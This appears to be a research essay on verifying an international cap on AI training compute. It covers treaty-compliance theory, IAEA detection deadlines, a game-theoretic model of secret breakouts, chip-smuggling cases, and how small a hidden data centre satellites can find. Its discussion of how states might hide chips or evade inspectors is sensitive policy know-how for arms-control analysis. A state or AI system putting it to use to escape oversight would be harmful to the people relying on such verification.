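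Looking at successful treaties can mislead in the opposite direction. In the early 1990s, a group of scholars noticed that states mostly keep their agreements and rarely punish violations. They concluded that enforcement matters little and that most violations come from vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that states may keep their treaties because they avoid signing difficult ones. They compare this to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes even though the school board has cut its rehearsals by 75 per cent. A board member decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

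Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, several famous arms agreements were shallow. The SALT II agreement of 1979 required some cuts in launchers and bombers, but it let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent, much as the United States and the Soviet Union had planned. They had little reason to cheat, so their compliance shows little about whether verification deters cheating.

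Deeper agreements need stronger punishments because states gain more by cheating on them. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent. In their model, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent survives if each country would answer a violation by raising its tariffs for two periods. Even the threat of raising them forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they show why a treaty that requires too much can fail even if both sides would gain from keeping it.

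The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one of the most ambitious arms agreements of its time, fits this pattern. Downs and colleagues describe Japanese violations as serious, systematic and often secret, and the United States missed most of them. Two American aircraft carriers were also about 3,000 tons over the 33,000-ton limit. The American violation is some evidence against the view of Koch and colleagues that authoritarian governments are more prone to cheat, although they also list a democracy among the violators. Weimar Germany secretly evaded the Treaty of Versailles because few Germans accepted a settlement forced on them after the First World War. An AI agreement that China signed under pressure, and that kept it permanently behind, might cause similar resentment.

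The INF Treaty seems to be a counterexample, since it abolished a whole class of missiles and had no formal penalties. Downs and colleagues accept that such agreements exist but question how much they made states do that they wouldn't have done anyway. Signing would have required the Soviet Union of 1980 to give up a great deal, but it required less of Gorbachev's government, which already wanted to cut military spending.

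Evidence that deterrence prevented a violation sometimes emerges when a government falls and outsiders can question its officials. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led survey of Iraq's weapons programmes concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to rebuild them once sanctions ended. He had largely held back for more than a decade while inspections, sanctions and the threat of attack continued. This is among the best evidence that fear of detection and punishment can restrain a state that wants to cheat. But restraining Iraq took very heavy pressure, and the United States invaded without recognising that the pressure had worked. A state that expects punishment even when it complies has much less reason to comply.

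### Three reasons to comply

A state may keep an agreement because it doesn't want what the agreement forbids, because it fears getting caught, or because it fears losing the agreement. These motives look the same from outside, but researchers can sometimes separate them by finding cases where one changed or was absent.

The Biological Weapons Convention isolates the first reason fairly well, because no member faced inspections. The United States ended its offensive programme, while the Soviet Union enlarged its own. President Nixon had announced the American decision in 1969, before the treaty existed, and it had nothing to do with verification. Fear of exposure may have helped keep the United States to that decision, since secrets were harder to keep there than in the Soviet Union.

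A lack of interest in cheating also seems to explain part of Russia's behaviour under New START. In the year after Russia suspended the treaty, American officials thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit slightly at times, but they saw no large increase. The inspectors had been gone since 2020, so fear of them can't explain this restraint. Russia may have had all the warheads it wanted, or may have wanted to avoid a race with the United States. However, American officials would probably still have detected a large expansion by satellite.

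A lack of interest in cheating would be a poor basis for an AI agreement. A cap on training would be a deep agreement in Downs and colleagues' sense, because companies in both countries would have to abandon their plans for ever larger runs. A government could still lose interest in cheating if it came to believe that it could not control the resulting model, since a breakout would then endanger it too. Baker and colleagues suggest that a near-miss or clear experimental evidence of severe danger might lead rivals to cooperate, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. But this restraint could end as soon as one side thought it had solved the control problem.

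A lack of verification can also give states a reason to cheat. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that an American disinformation campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the United States had never ended its own programme. Inspections could have reduced that suspicion, though the Soviet Union probably had other motives too. Under the training cap, inspections could also reduce the suspicions of a state that wanted to cheat only as insurance.

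The effect of fear of detection is harder to separate from other causes. Iraq in the 1990s provides stronger evidence of it than the INF Treaty does. INF inspections ended in 2001, and Russia was probably working on a banned missile, the 9M729, within a few years, but its interests changed in the same period. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and Russian leaders complained that China and other neighbours could have missiles that Russia could not. The inspections might also have missed the 9M729. They covered sites that the treaty listed, and the permanent American inspectors were stationed outside a factory in Votkinsk, while a company in Yekaterinburg developed the missile.

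Detection may deter some violations even if no punishment follows. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, whom Downs and colleagues criticise, argued that a high chance of discovery lowers the expected benefit of cheating. Their argument is most convincing when the benefit depends on secrecy. A surprise attack is worth much less once the victim knows it is coming, but the radar at Krasnoyarsk would have given the same early warning whether or not the Americans knew it was there. A secretly trained AI model falls in between, because exposure would alert the rival and might start a race, but the state would still have the model.

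Checks can also reduce the gain from violations they fail to detect. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) describes two effects of verification: it changes the chance of detection and the value of the evasion to the evader. The second effect could be large for AI. If inspections limit a state to 1,000 hidden chips, it needs about eight years to reach the example cap. Even if the state were never caught, its model would probably be out of date by the time it was trained. Lowering G this way does not depend on anyone's willingness to punish, which is a great advantage given how rarely governments have punished violations.

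The third reason, fear of losing the agreement, helped end the Krasnoyarsk dispute. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that dismantling the radar was saving the ABM Treaty and opening the way to an agreement on strategic arms, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). But the Soviet Union had already valued the ABM Treaty when it decided to build the radar, because the treaty had spared it an expensive race in missile defences and let it concentrate on offensive missiles. It built the radar anyway because it doubted that the Americans would treat it as a serious breach. When both sides value an agreement highly, each has more to lose by cheating, but a threat to end the agreement over one violation is also less credible.

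The same would be true of the training cap. If both governments believed that an unrestricted race could end in disaster, each would want to keep the cap. Each might also expect the other to forgive a small violation for the same reason, and several forgiven violations could add up to a decisive lead. Waiting to see whether the cheating stops is also risky, because a government may have to respond to a new model within months, and the Krasnoyarsk dispute took six years.

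Koch and colleagues recommend deciding on likely responses before violations occur. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further by including a response in the agreement itself. Any of its main parties could restore UN sanctions without facing a veto in the Security Council, and Britain, France and Germany used this right in 2025. An AI agreement could let the injured country exceed the cap by as much as the cheater had. That threat would be credible because the injured country might want to exceed the cap anyway. But carrying it out would only restore the balance, and only if the injured country had enough chips and staff ready to catch up. Keeping them ready would look to the other side much like preparing for a breakout.

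## How quickly must cheating be found?

Letting the injured country match a cheater's extra training restores the balance only if the matching starts soon enough. The response window is the time from the start of secret cheating until a response would no longer help. The verifier has to find the violation, confirm it and act on it within that window. Nuclear inspectors have worked to such deadlines since the 1970s, and a recent economic model is designed to calculate one for AI.

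### Nuclear deadlines

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks on nuclear material. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the IAEA's template for agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons, sets two aims for safeguards. Inspectors should detect in good time when a state diverts significant quantities of material, and deter diversion "by the risk of early detection". The template gave no figures for either aim, so in 1977 an advisory group of experts proposed some.

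A significant quantity is roughly the smallest amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium, while for uranium it depends on enrichment, which is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction.

The deadline is based on the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA (2022) estimates this time assuming the state has already built the factories it needs, rehearsed with dummy parts and finished the rest of the weapon. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA said the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time, and it set the goals in the last column.

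| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or chemical compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

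These goals applied where the IAEA had not ruled out secret nuclear work. Inspectors could take longer where it had, so the deadline depended partly on what a state might be hiding elsewhere. The IAEA still uses the same quantities and conversion times, but it now plans its checks for each state after analysing how that state could obtain material for a weapon.

The IAEA's detection goals seem too slow for the most dangerous material. Cochran (2005) pointed out in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts in 7 to 10 days, while inspectors had a month to notice that it was missing. That conversion time is realistic, because in 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Even a ten-day goal would not have solved the problem, because the parts would have been ready before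 IAEA staff could report to their board and the board could report to the UN Security Council. In practice, inspectors also visited less often than the goals required.

More frequent visits would not catch every diversion, because plants that extract plutonium from used fuel cannot measure it exactly. Cochran estimated that a state with a large plant could divert a significant quantity within about a month without exceeding the normal measurement error.

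This is a strong argument against relying on the goals to stop a state determined to build a bomb. It is weaker as an argument about deterrence, because a state caught after a month still faces the consequences. The IAEA promises credible rather than absolute assurance that states are complying. It calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", but expects better detection to deter more.

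### From kilograms to chips

A hidden AI cluster also has something like a conversion time. For example, 10,000 H100-equivalents need 290 days to reach the example cap. A verifier that wants to stop the run has to find the cluster and respond within that time. The limit of 1,000 unaccounted-for chips suggested earlier would serve as the significant quantity.

Nuclear conversion times hardly change. The IAEA's 2001 and 2022 glossaries give identical estimates, and 8 kilograms of plutonium is no easier to shape two years into a treaty than at the start. But a country's stock of AI chips can grow throughout an agreement, and the more chips it has, the less time a secret project needs.

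Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, bases a model on this difference in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, agree to a 36-month pause. The pause is stricter than the training cap because both countries stop all research that would make their AI more capable, though they continue safety research.

If the follower secretly carries on from the first day, it takes 12 months to catch up with the leader, twice its original lag. At first, 81 per cent of its progress comes from picking up the leader's methods. As it gets closer, it has fewer methods left to pick up and must rely on its own slower research. Gan treats a response as too late once the follower overtakes the leader. Cheating must therefore be found within 12 months, minus any time the leader needs to restart its programme, which the main example sets at zero.

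### A one-in-three chance

Each country's payoff depends on what both of them do:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Breakout: the country advances secretly and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Cooperation: both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Race: both countries advance | 1.0 |
| Waiting: the country stays paused while its rival breaks out | 0.6 |

Gan calculates these numbers from simpler ones. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control of the future is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both advance. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2.

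Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever its rival does, so they race and get 1.0 each. With monitoring, the leader may discover a breakout in time and restart, which leaves both countries in the race. If p is the probability that this happens, cheating does not pay when:

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

Solving for p gives:

p ≥ (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 0.7 / 2.2 ≈ 32%

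This is the earlier deterrence condition with a gain of 0.7 and a loss of 1.5. The response is restorative in Iklé's sense. In the model, it deters cheating because both countries value the agreement much more than the race.

The model also converts this probability into a speed. While a country is cheating, findings arrive at random at an average rate of m a month, so the chance that none arrives during a window of w months is e^(−m × w). That chance has to be no more than 68 per cent, which requires:

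m ≥ 0.383 / w

For a 12-month window, m is about 0.032 findings a month. The average wait for a finding is then about 31 months, but because findings arrive at random, about a third of breakouts would still be found within the window.

This standard is easy to meet on declared chips. In the earlier example of a hidden run on 10,000 of 200,000 chips, eight checks over the whole window would be enough. The verifier would probably spend most of its monitoring budget looking for undeclared sites, which have no records to sample.

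### Why the window shrinks

Gan assumes that both countries double their computing power every six months during the pause, and that research speeds up with the square root of computing power. After 24 months, each country has 16 times its starting computing power, and a secret project's own research would run four times as fast. The capability gap has not changed, but the follower would now need only 5.74 months to close it.

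If the window is shorter, the verifier must make findings faster, which costs more. In the main example, monitoring costs each country 27 × m. At the start this is about 0.86, more than half of the 1.5 that each country gains by cooperating instead of racing. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, so m cannot exceed 0.056. At that rate the window must be at least 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.9 months.

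| Months into the pause | Window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff from cooperation after paying for them | Chance that a breakout succeeds with the most monitoring both would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | 51% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | 57% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | 62% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | 67% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | 73% |

The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would burden each country more than the agreement benefits it. Before month 18.9, cooperation is possible but not certain, because a country that expects its rival to race will race too.

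How long cooperation can last depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.45 months is enough and cooperation can last until month 31.8. By then the pause is so close to its end that the leader would restart on schedule before a new breakout could overtake it. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.8 months but have only 12 at the start, so cooperation never begins.

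Slow responses also end cooperation sooner. If the leader takes one month to restart, cooperation ends at month 14.8, and if it takes two, at month 10.9. Investigating whether an alarm is genuine would delay the restart in the same way. Two months of questions and site visits, which would be quick by the standards of past arms control, could shorten the agreement by eight months.

A treaty also can't rely on a fixed deadline like those in the IAEA's 2001 glossary. Suppose the parties agree to find any breakout within a year, and the follower starts one in month 12 of the pause. An inspector who discovers it ten months later has met the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader 8.6 months after the breakout began. Gan suggests deadlines that shorten over time, or an earlier restart.

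Gan also proposes making the agreement more valuable. If the follower promised to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors could verify that it did, a catastrophe during the pause would be less likely. In the model, reducing that risk from 10 to 6.8 per cent raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Both countries would then have less reason to cheat and would pay more for monitoring, so cooperation could last until month 25.5.

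The parties could also address the cause directly by limiting the supply of new chips, which they would jointly control under Plan A. The model takes the growth of computing power as given, but if the parties stopped adding chips, the window in the model would stay the same length until they resumed. That would matter a great deal for Plan A, whose pause lasts five years, but it would leave fewer chips for serving customers and for safety research.

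### Deterrence without safety

Monitoring that is just enough to deter a breakout still leaves an attempt with a 68 per cent chance of success. Even if both countries spent their entire gain from cooperation on monitoring, a breakout at the start of the pause would still succeed 51 per cent of the time. That chance rises as the window shrinks, reaching 68 per cent at month 18.9, when the most monitoring they would buy is only just enough to deter.

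A government that wanted safety as well as deterrence might ask for a 90 per cent chance of detection. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA used 90 per cent as the "high" level for checks on nuclear accounts and 20 per cent as the "low" one. In the model, a 90 per cent chance of finding a breakout within 12 months requires 0.19 findings a month, six times the rate needed for deterrence. At the baseline price, this would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Even at the start of the pause, monitoring would have to become about 71 per cent cheaper before both countries would pay for this level.

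The low detection rate does no harm if the leader has judged the follower's payoffs correctly. But if the follower values a successful breakout at 4.0 instead of 3.2, deterring it takes a 50 per cent chance of detection, and the most the two countries would buy at the start is 49 per cent. This fairly small misjudgement would leave the leader with an agreement that did not deter the follower and about an even chance of missing the breakout.

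Inspectors can achieve a high chance of detection with much less effort for declared chips than for undeclared sites. In the example of 200,000 chips, raising the chance from 32 to 90 per cent takes 45 checks instead of eight. Negotiators could therefore insist on a high chance of detection wherever there are records to sample, and accept a lower one only for undeclared sites.

### How much weight can the dates bear?

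Gan acknowledges having no evidence to guide the values assigned to survival and strategic control, and says the dates depend on the chosen inputs. Changing only the risks can move the dates a long way. Gan's payoffs are based on a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, but the AI Futures Project scenario used for the rest of the model implies about 80 per cent. At that level, a leader that discovered a breakout would at first rather stay paused than join the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and after 6.1 months the leader's threat to restart becomes credible. With the higher risk, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

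A lower risk of catastrophe does not necessarily help. If full-speed development by one country carried a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent, the threat to restart would be credible from the first day. But the countries would also gain less from avoiding a race, and at the baseline price they would stop paying for enough monitoring within days. The finding that the window shrinks is therefore much firmer than the figure of month 18.9, since it depends only on a growing supply of computing power and a follower that does some research of its own.

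The model also assumes that there are no false alarms. Suppose that a compliant pause had a 10 per cent chance of ending in a race because of a false alarm, and that a cheating country faced the same chance on top of the risk of its cheating being detected. The gain from cooperation would fall from 1.5 to 1.35, the countries would pay for less monitoring, and cooperation would end at around month 16. The model counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets that inspectors might learn, which could make a government refuse a level of monitoring it could easily afford.

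The assumptions about responses are even more optimistic. One is that finding cheating in the last week of the window restores the same equal race as finding it in the first, although by then the leader would have lost almost all its lead. The other is that the leader responds every time, which governments have often failed to do. If the follower expected a response only 60 per cent of the time, the verifier would have to detect 53 per cent of breakouts, again more than the two countries would pay for.

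The model may make the problem look harder than it is by treating overtaking the paused leader as decisive in itself. In Gan's simulation, even when a follower overtakes during the pause, the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, at month 39.6. A temporary lead is decisive only if the follower can use it to do something irreversible, such as launch an attack that disables the leader's programme.

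The follower in the main example is also very weak. Its own research is only as productive as it would be with 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power, and it keeps up mainly by learning from the leader. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and cooperation would never begin at the baseline price. Cooperation could begin at half that price, because a window of 3.45 months would be enough.

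If the two countries start level, whichever one cheats is ahead from the first day. The other has time to respond only if the cheater needs a larger lead before it can do anything decisive. If it needs the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation can last until month 12.4 at the baseline price. If six months' worth is enough, the two countries can't afford to deter each other even on the first day.

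## Can a state hide AI chips from the checks?

Random checks cover only the data centres that a state has declared. However many checks it passes, the state could still have a million hidden chips.

A commenter on Cankaya's overview objected that the design needs at least a chip-tracking system that both sides trust. Otherwise, a government could work with its own companies to build data centres unknown to the verifier. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, Cankaya agrees that this is a "very important, upstream problem" but treats it as out of scope, because he thinks the solutions are more political than technical. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), his paper with colleagues on network taps, also sets undeclared hardware aside.

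This division of labour is fair, because no improvement to a network tap would enable it to locate a building. But Cankaya is only partly right about the politics. While governments do have to agree on chip registers and on the right to visit suspicious sites, how small a data centre a satellite can recognise is a technical question, and researchers have begun to measure this.

### Owners and addresses

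Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, to show how much outsiders can already find out about who owns AI chips. Of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China but not to a particular company. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

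Inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI used building permits, company documents and satellite images to search for facilities, but those it located hold only 15 per cent of the chips, or about 3 million. It searched only for large sites, so a broader search would find more.

Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips to an owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100-equivalents could reach the example cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in three days, so the limit is not very reassuring. It also holds only if a state can't hide chips whose owner is known, which is doubtful when the owner answers to that state's government.

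Outsiders know least about the AI chips in China. A separate Epoch AI database of computing clusters covered 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity in early 2025, but only about 2 per cent of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China.

Inspectors could also compare a state's declaration with outside estimates of its total stock. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on how much compute its AI industry seems to need. A separate estimate based on supply gave almost the same figure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, implies a total of about 2 million at the end of 2025. Some of the difference may reflect different dates. Even so, a declaration that matched one of these estimates would prove very little, because a gap of 800,000 is large enough to hide 80 clusters of 10,000 chips.

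### How small a site can a satellite find?

The clearest outward sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and must remove the same amount of heat. The computers would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but cooling plant of that capacity is normally found on a much larger building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites with this much computing power. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

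The limit of 10 megawatts comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres. It found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are very weak evidence, because a classifier that found half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range, which is about 3,200 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Agencies searching a whole country would also need to know how many ordinary buildings the classifier flags by mistake.

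These results are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. That many would be enough to reach the example cap in a month.

Electricity records provide a second clue, because data centres draw power steadily day and night. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A search for sites that use 0.1 megawatts would turn up millions of ordinary businesses in the United States alone. The verifier would also need help from electricity companies in the country it suspects. The records are still useful when combined with satellite images, since an ordinary-looking building may use an unusual amount of power.

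### Smuggled chips

Smuggling cases show how investigators find diverted chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million "chips" is therefore probably in H100-equivalents too.

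Indictments and press investigations account for about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, almost 90 per cent of them from two cases. To estimate the total, Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. A second method, based on the number of dealers in China and how much they sell, gives a median of 700,000. The medians are close enough to be somewhat reassuring, but both methods have ranges that run from about 200,000 to well over a million.

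The larger of the two cases concerns servers from the American company Super Micro. Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023 and involved $2.5 billion of technology. They charged three people in March 2026, and one of them, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The indictment says he lied to a Commerce Department officer during an inspection in December 2025, when the servers in question had already gone to China. In the other case, NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that prosecutors arrested the owner of a Californian computer company in October 2026 over $300 million of chips that he allegedly shipped in 2023 and 2024.

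The other large case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Press reports cited by Epoch AI say it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that officials asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean authorities in June, the same month Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on November 23, 2026. Megaspeed says it complies with American export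 controls.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, first publicly acknowledged chip smuggling on December 3, when he told a Senate committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said Nvidia still had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, although some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments had been blocked. He said the diversion happened among "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He first suspected diversion "around 2025", according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. If the indictment is right, the Super Micro scheme had been running for more than a year by then.

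Prosecutors brought the Super Micro charges 29 months after the alleged scheme began, long enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents to reach the example cap three times. Detection took less time than that, because prosecutors need evidence that will stand up in court before they bring charges. Epoch AI notes that the indictment came long after the Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to one of the buyers. A treaty verifier could act sooner, on weaker evidence.

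Epoch AI also points out that detection is easier than interception, because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. This helps deterrence, since a smuggler who escapes today may still face charges years later. It helps a verifier with a 12-month response window much less, because the chips may have finished their work before anyone learns of them.

A treaty would give investigators advantages they lacked in these cases, including a register of chips and access to Chinese data centres. But the smugglers bought from American companies, so American prosecutors could demand the invoices and messages. A state that diverted chips from its own factories would leave no such records in the rival country. The smuggled chips are also already in China. Beijing could leave them out of its declaration under a new treaty, and American export records would not show where they were.

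### The hidden share under Plan A

Astral Codex Ten reports that, under Plan A, the AI Futures Project expects the two countries to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most of these are in data centres too large to hide, and the countries would trace the others through sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects estimates how much AI computing power China could hide without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. Assuming that both governments act competently, the estimate is between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's total, with 80 per cent confidence. American officials might still have strong suspicions, and would then have to decide how to respond to an ambiguous alarm.

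The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, ten times today's stock. On that basis, between 200,000 and 2.8 million would be hidden. The project's median was 1.5 million, or 0.75 per cent of the total, which is separate from the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors fail to locate. The secret project in the scenario has about 500,000.

The record of smuggling suggests that these estimates are optimistic. If Epoch AI's figures are right, neither prosecutors nor reporters have found about 380,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. That is 1.9 per cent of the present world stock, more than the top of Plan A's range. But smugglers had about three years rather than one, and faced weaker enforcement than Plan A calls for. Plan A's range is therefore plausible only if the United States becomes much better at tracking chips before the deal begins.

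Some critics think 1.5 million is dangerously high. One calculated that if a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the hidden chips could run more than a million simulated brains. The reply was that the figure does not allow for the chance that the United States finds the project later. The comparison with brains is also a poor guide to what the project could do, since nobody has software that can run a human mind on an H100.

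Another critic asked why a secret project would need more than ten years to make the progress an open race would make in one. The answer was that it would have 500,000 chips, about 200 times fewer than the roughly 100 million doing AI research in the open. Gan's assumption that research speeds up with the square root of computing power gives a similar result. The square root of 200 is about 14, so the secret project would need about 14 years to match one year of open research. With 1.5 million chips it would need about eight, which is less than the decade that Plan A relies on. The project would be faster still if it could use ideas from open research, and Plan A requires AI companies to publish theirs.

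Others think Plan A gives too much weight to the threat of secret projects. One commenter thought AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use, so a state that couldn't replace them might lose most of its hidden stock before finishing its project. The commenter also put the chance that spies would uncover such a project at over 70 per cent. That is more than twice the 32 per cent chance that deters a breakout in Gan's model, although in the model the discovery must also come within 12 months.

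All of these estimates are far above the limit of 1,000 unaccounted-for H100-equivalents suggested earlier for the training cap. Even 0.1 per cent of today's stock is about 20,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach the cap in 145 days. Counting chips can't meet that limit by itself, so the verifier would also have to deter states from using the chips they had hidden.

### People who know

A hidden data centre needs builders, technicians and researchers, and any of them might talk. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned AI research and ranks whistleblowers first among those aimed at secret projects. Scher models the rewards for whistleblowers on an American programme that gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A state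 caught breaking a treaty might pay no fine, so the rewards would have to come from a separate fund. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which may matter more than money to someone who expects prison at home.

The chance that someone reports a hidden site depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose that each of them has a 1 in 200 chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is 63 per cent if 200 people know and about 10 per cent if 20 know. For the chance to reach the 32 per cent in Gan's model, 77 people would have to know.

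This calculation assumes that people decide independently whether to blow the whistle, whereas a government can choose loyal staff and frighten all of them at once. The first important defection from the huge Soviet biological weapons programme came almost 18 years after the decision to expand it, and an AI project might need far fewer people. Whistleblowers are much more promising against a network of small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* estimates that secretly training a model this way would take tens of thousands of separate installations, and that technicians would have to visit each one.

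Inspectors can also question people who have not come forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit, and Scher proposes similar interviews with AI researchers, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country present. The convention also allows short-notice inspections anywhere in a member state, and the state cannot refuse them, but no member has ever requested one. A similar right in an AI treaty would be a weak deterrent if governments were equally reluctant to use it.

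Spies may become more valuable as AI improves. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), in a CIA journal, argues that agencies will depend more on human sources because AI will make technical surveillance cheap and false information widespread. But it notes that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate, making those sources harder to recruit and protect.

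### When smaller sites become dangerous

The size of the site that inspectors must find depends on the treaty's compute cap. The published proposals that name a figure set caps from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how many H100-equivalents would reach each cap in about 290 days, running at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Cap (FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed | Power | How visible the site is |
|---|---|---|---|
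| 10²⁷ | 100,000 | 100 MW | Difficult to hide even for a state that tries |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 10 MW | Satellites can usually find it if nobody hides it |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from a hospital or hotel |
| 10²⁴ | 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive outward sign |

If better algorithms halved the required computation every year (an illustrative rate), the size of site that mattered would fall from 10,000 chips to 1,000 in just over three years and to 100 in less than seven.

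Once the computation needed to train a model has halved three times, a site with 1,000 chips that would have taken eight years could train an equally capable model in one year with the same chips. Inspectors would therefore have to keep looking for sites that they could safely have ignored at the start. This weakens Koopmanschap and Barten's argument that, if the tracking of new chips works, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins.

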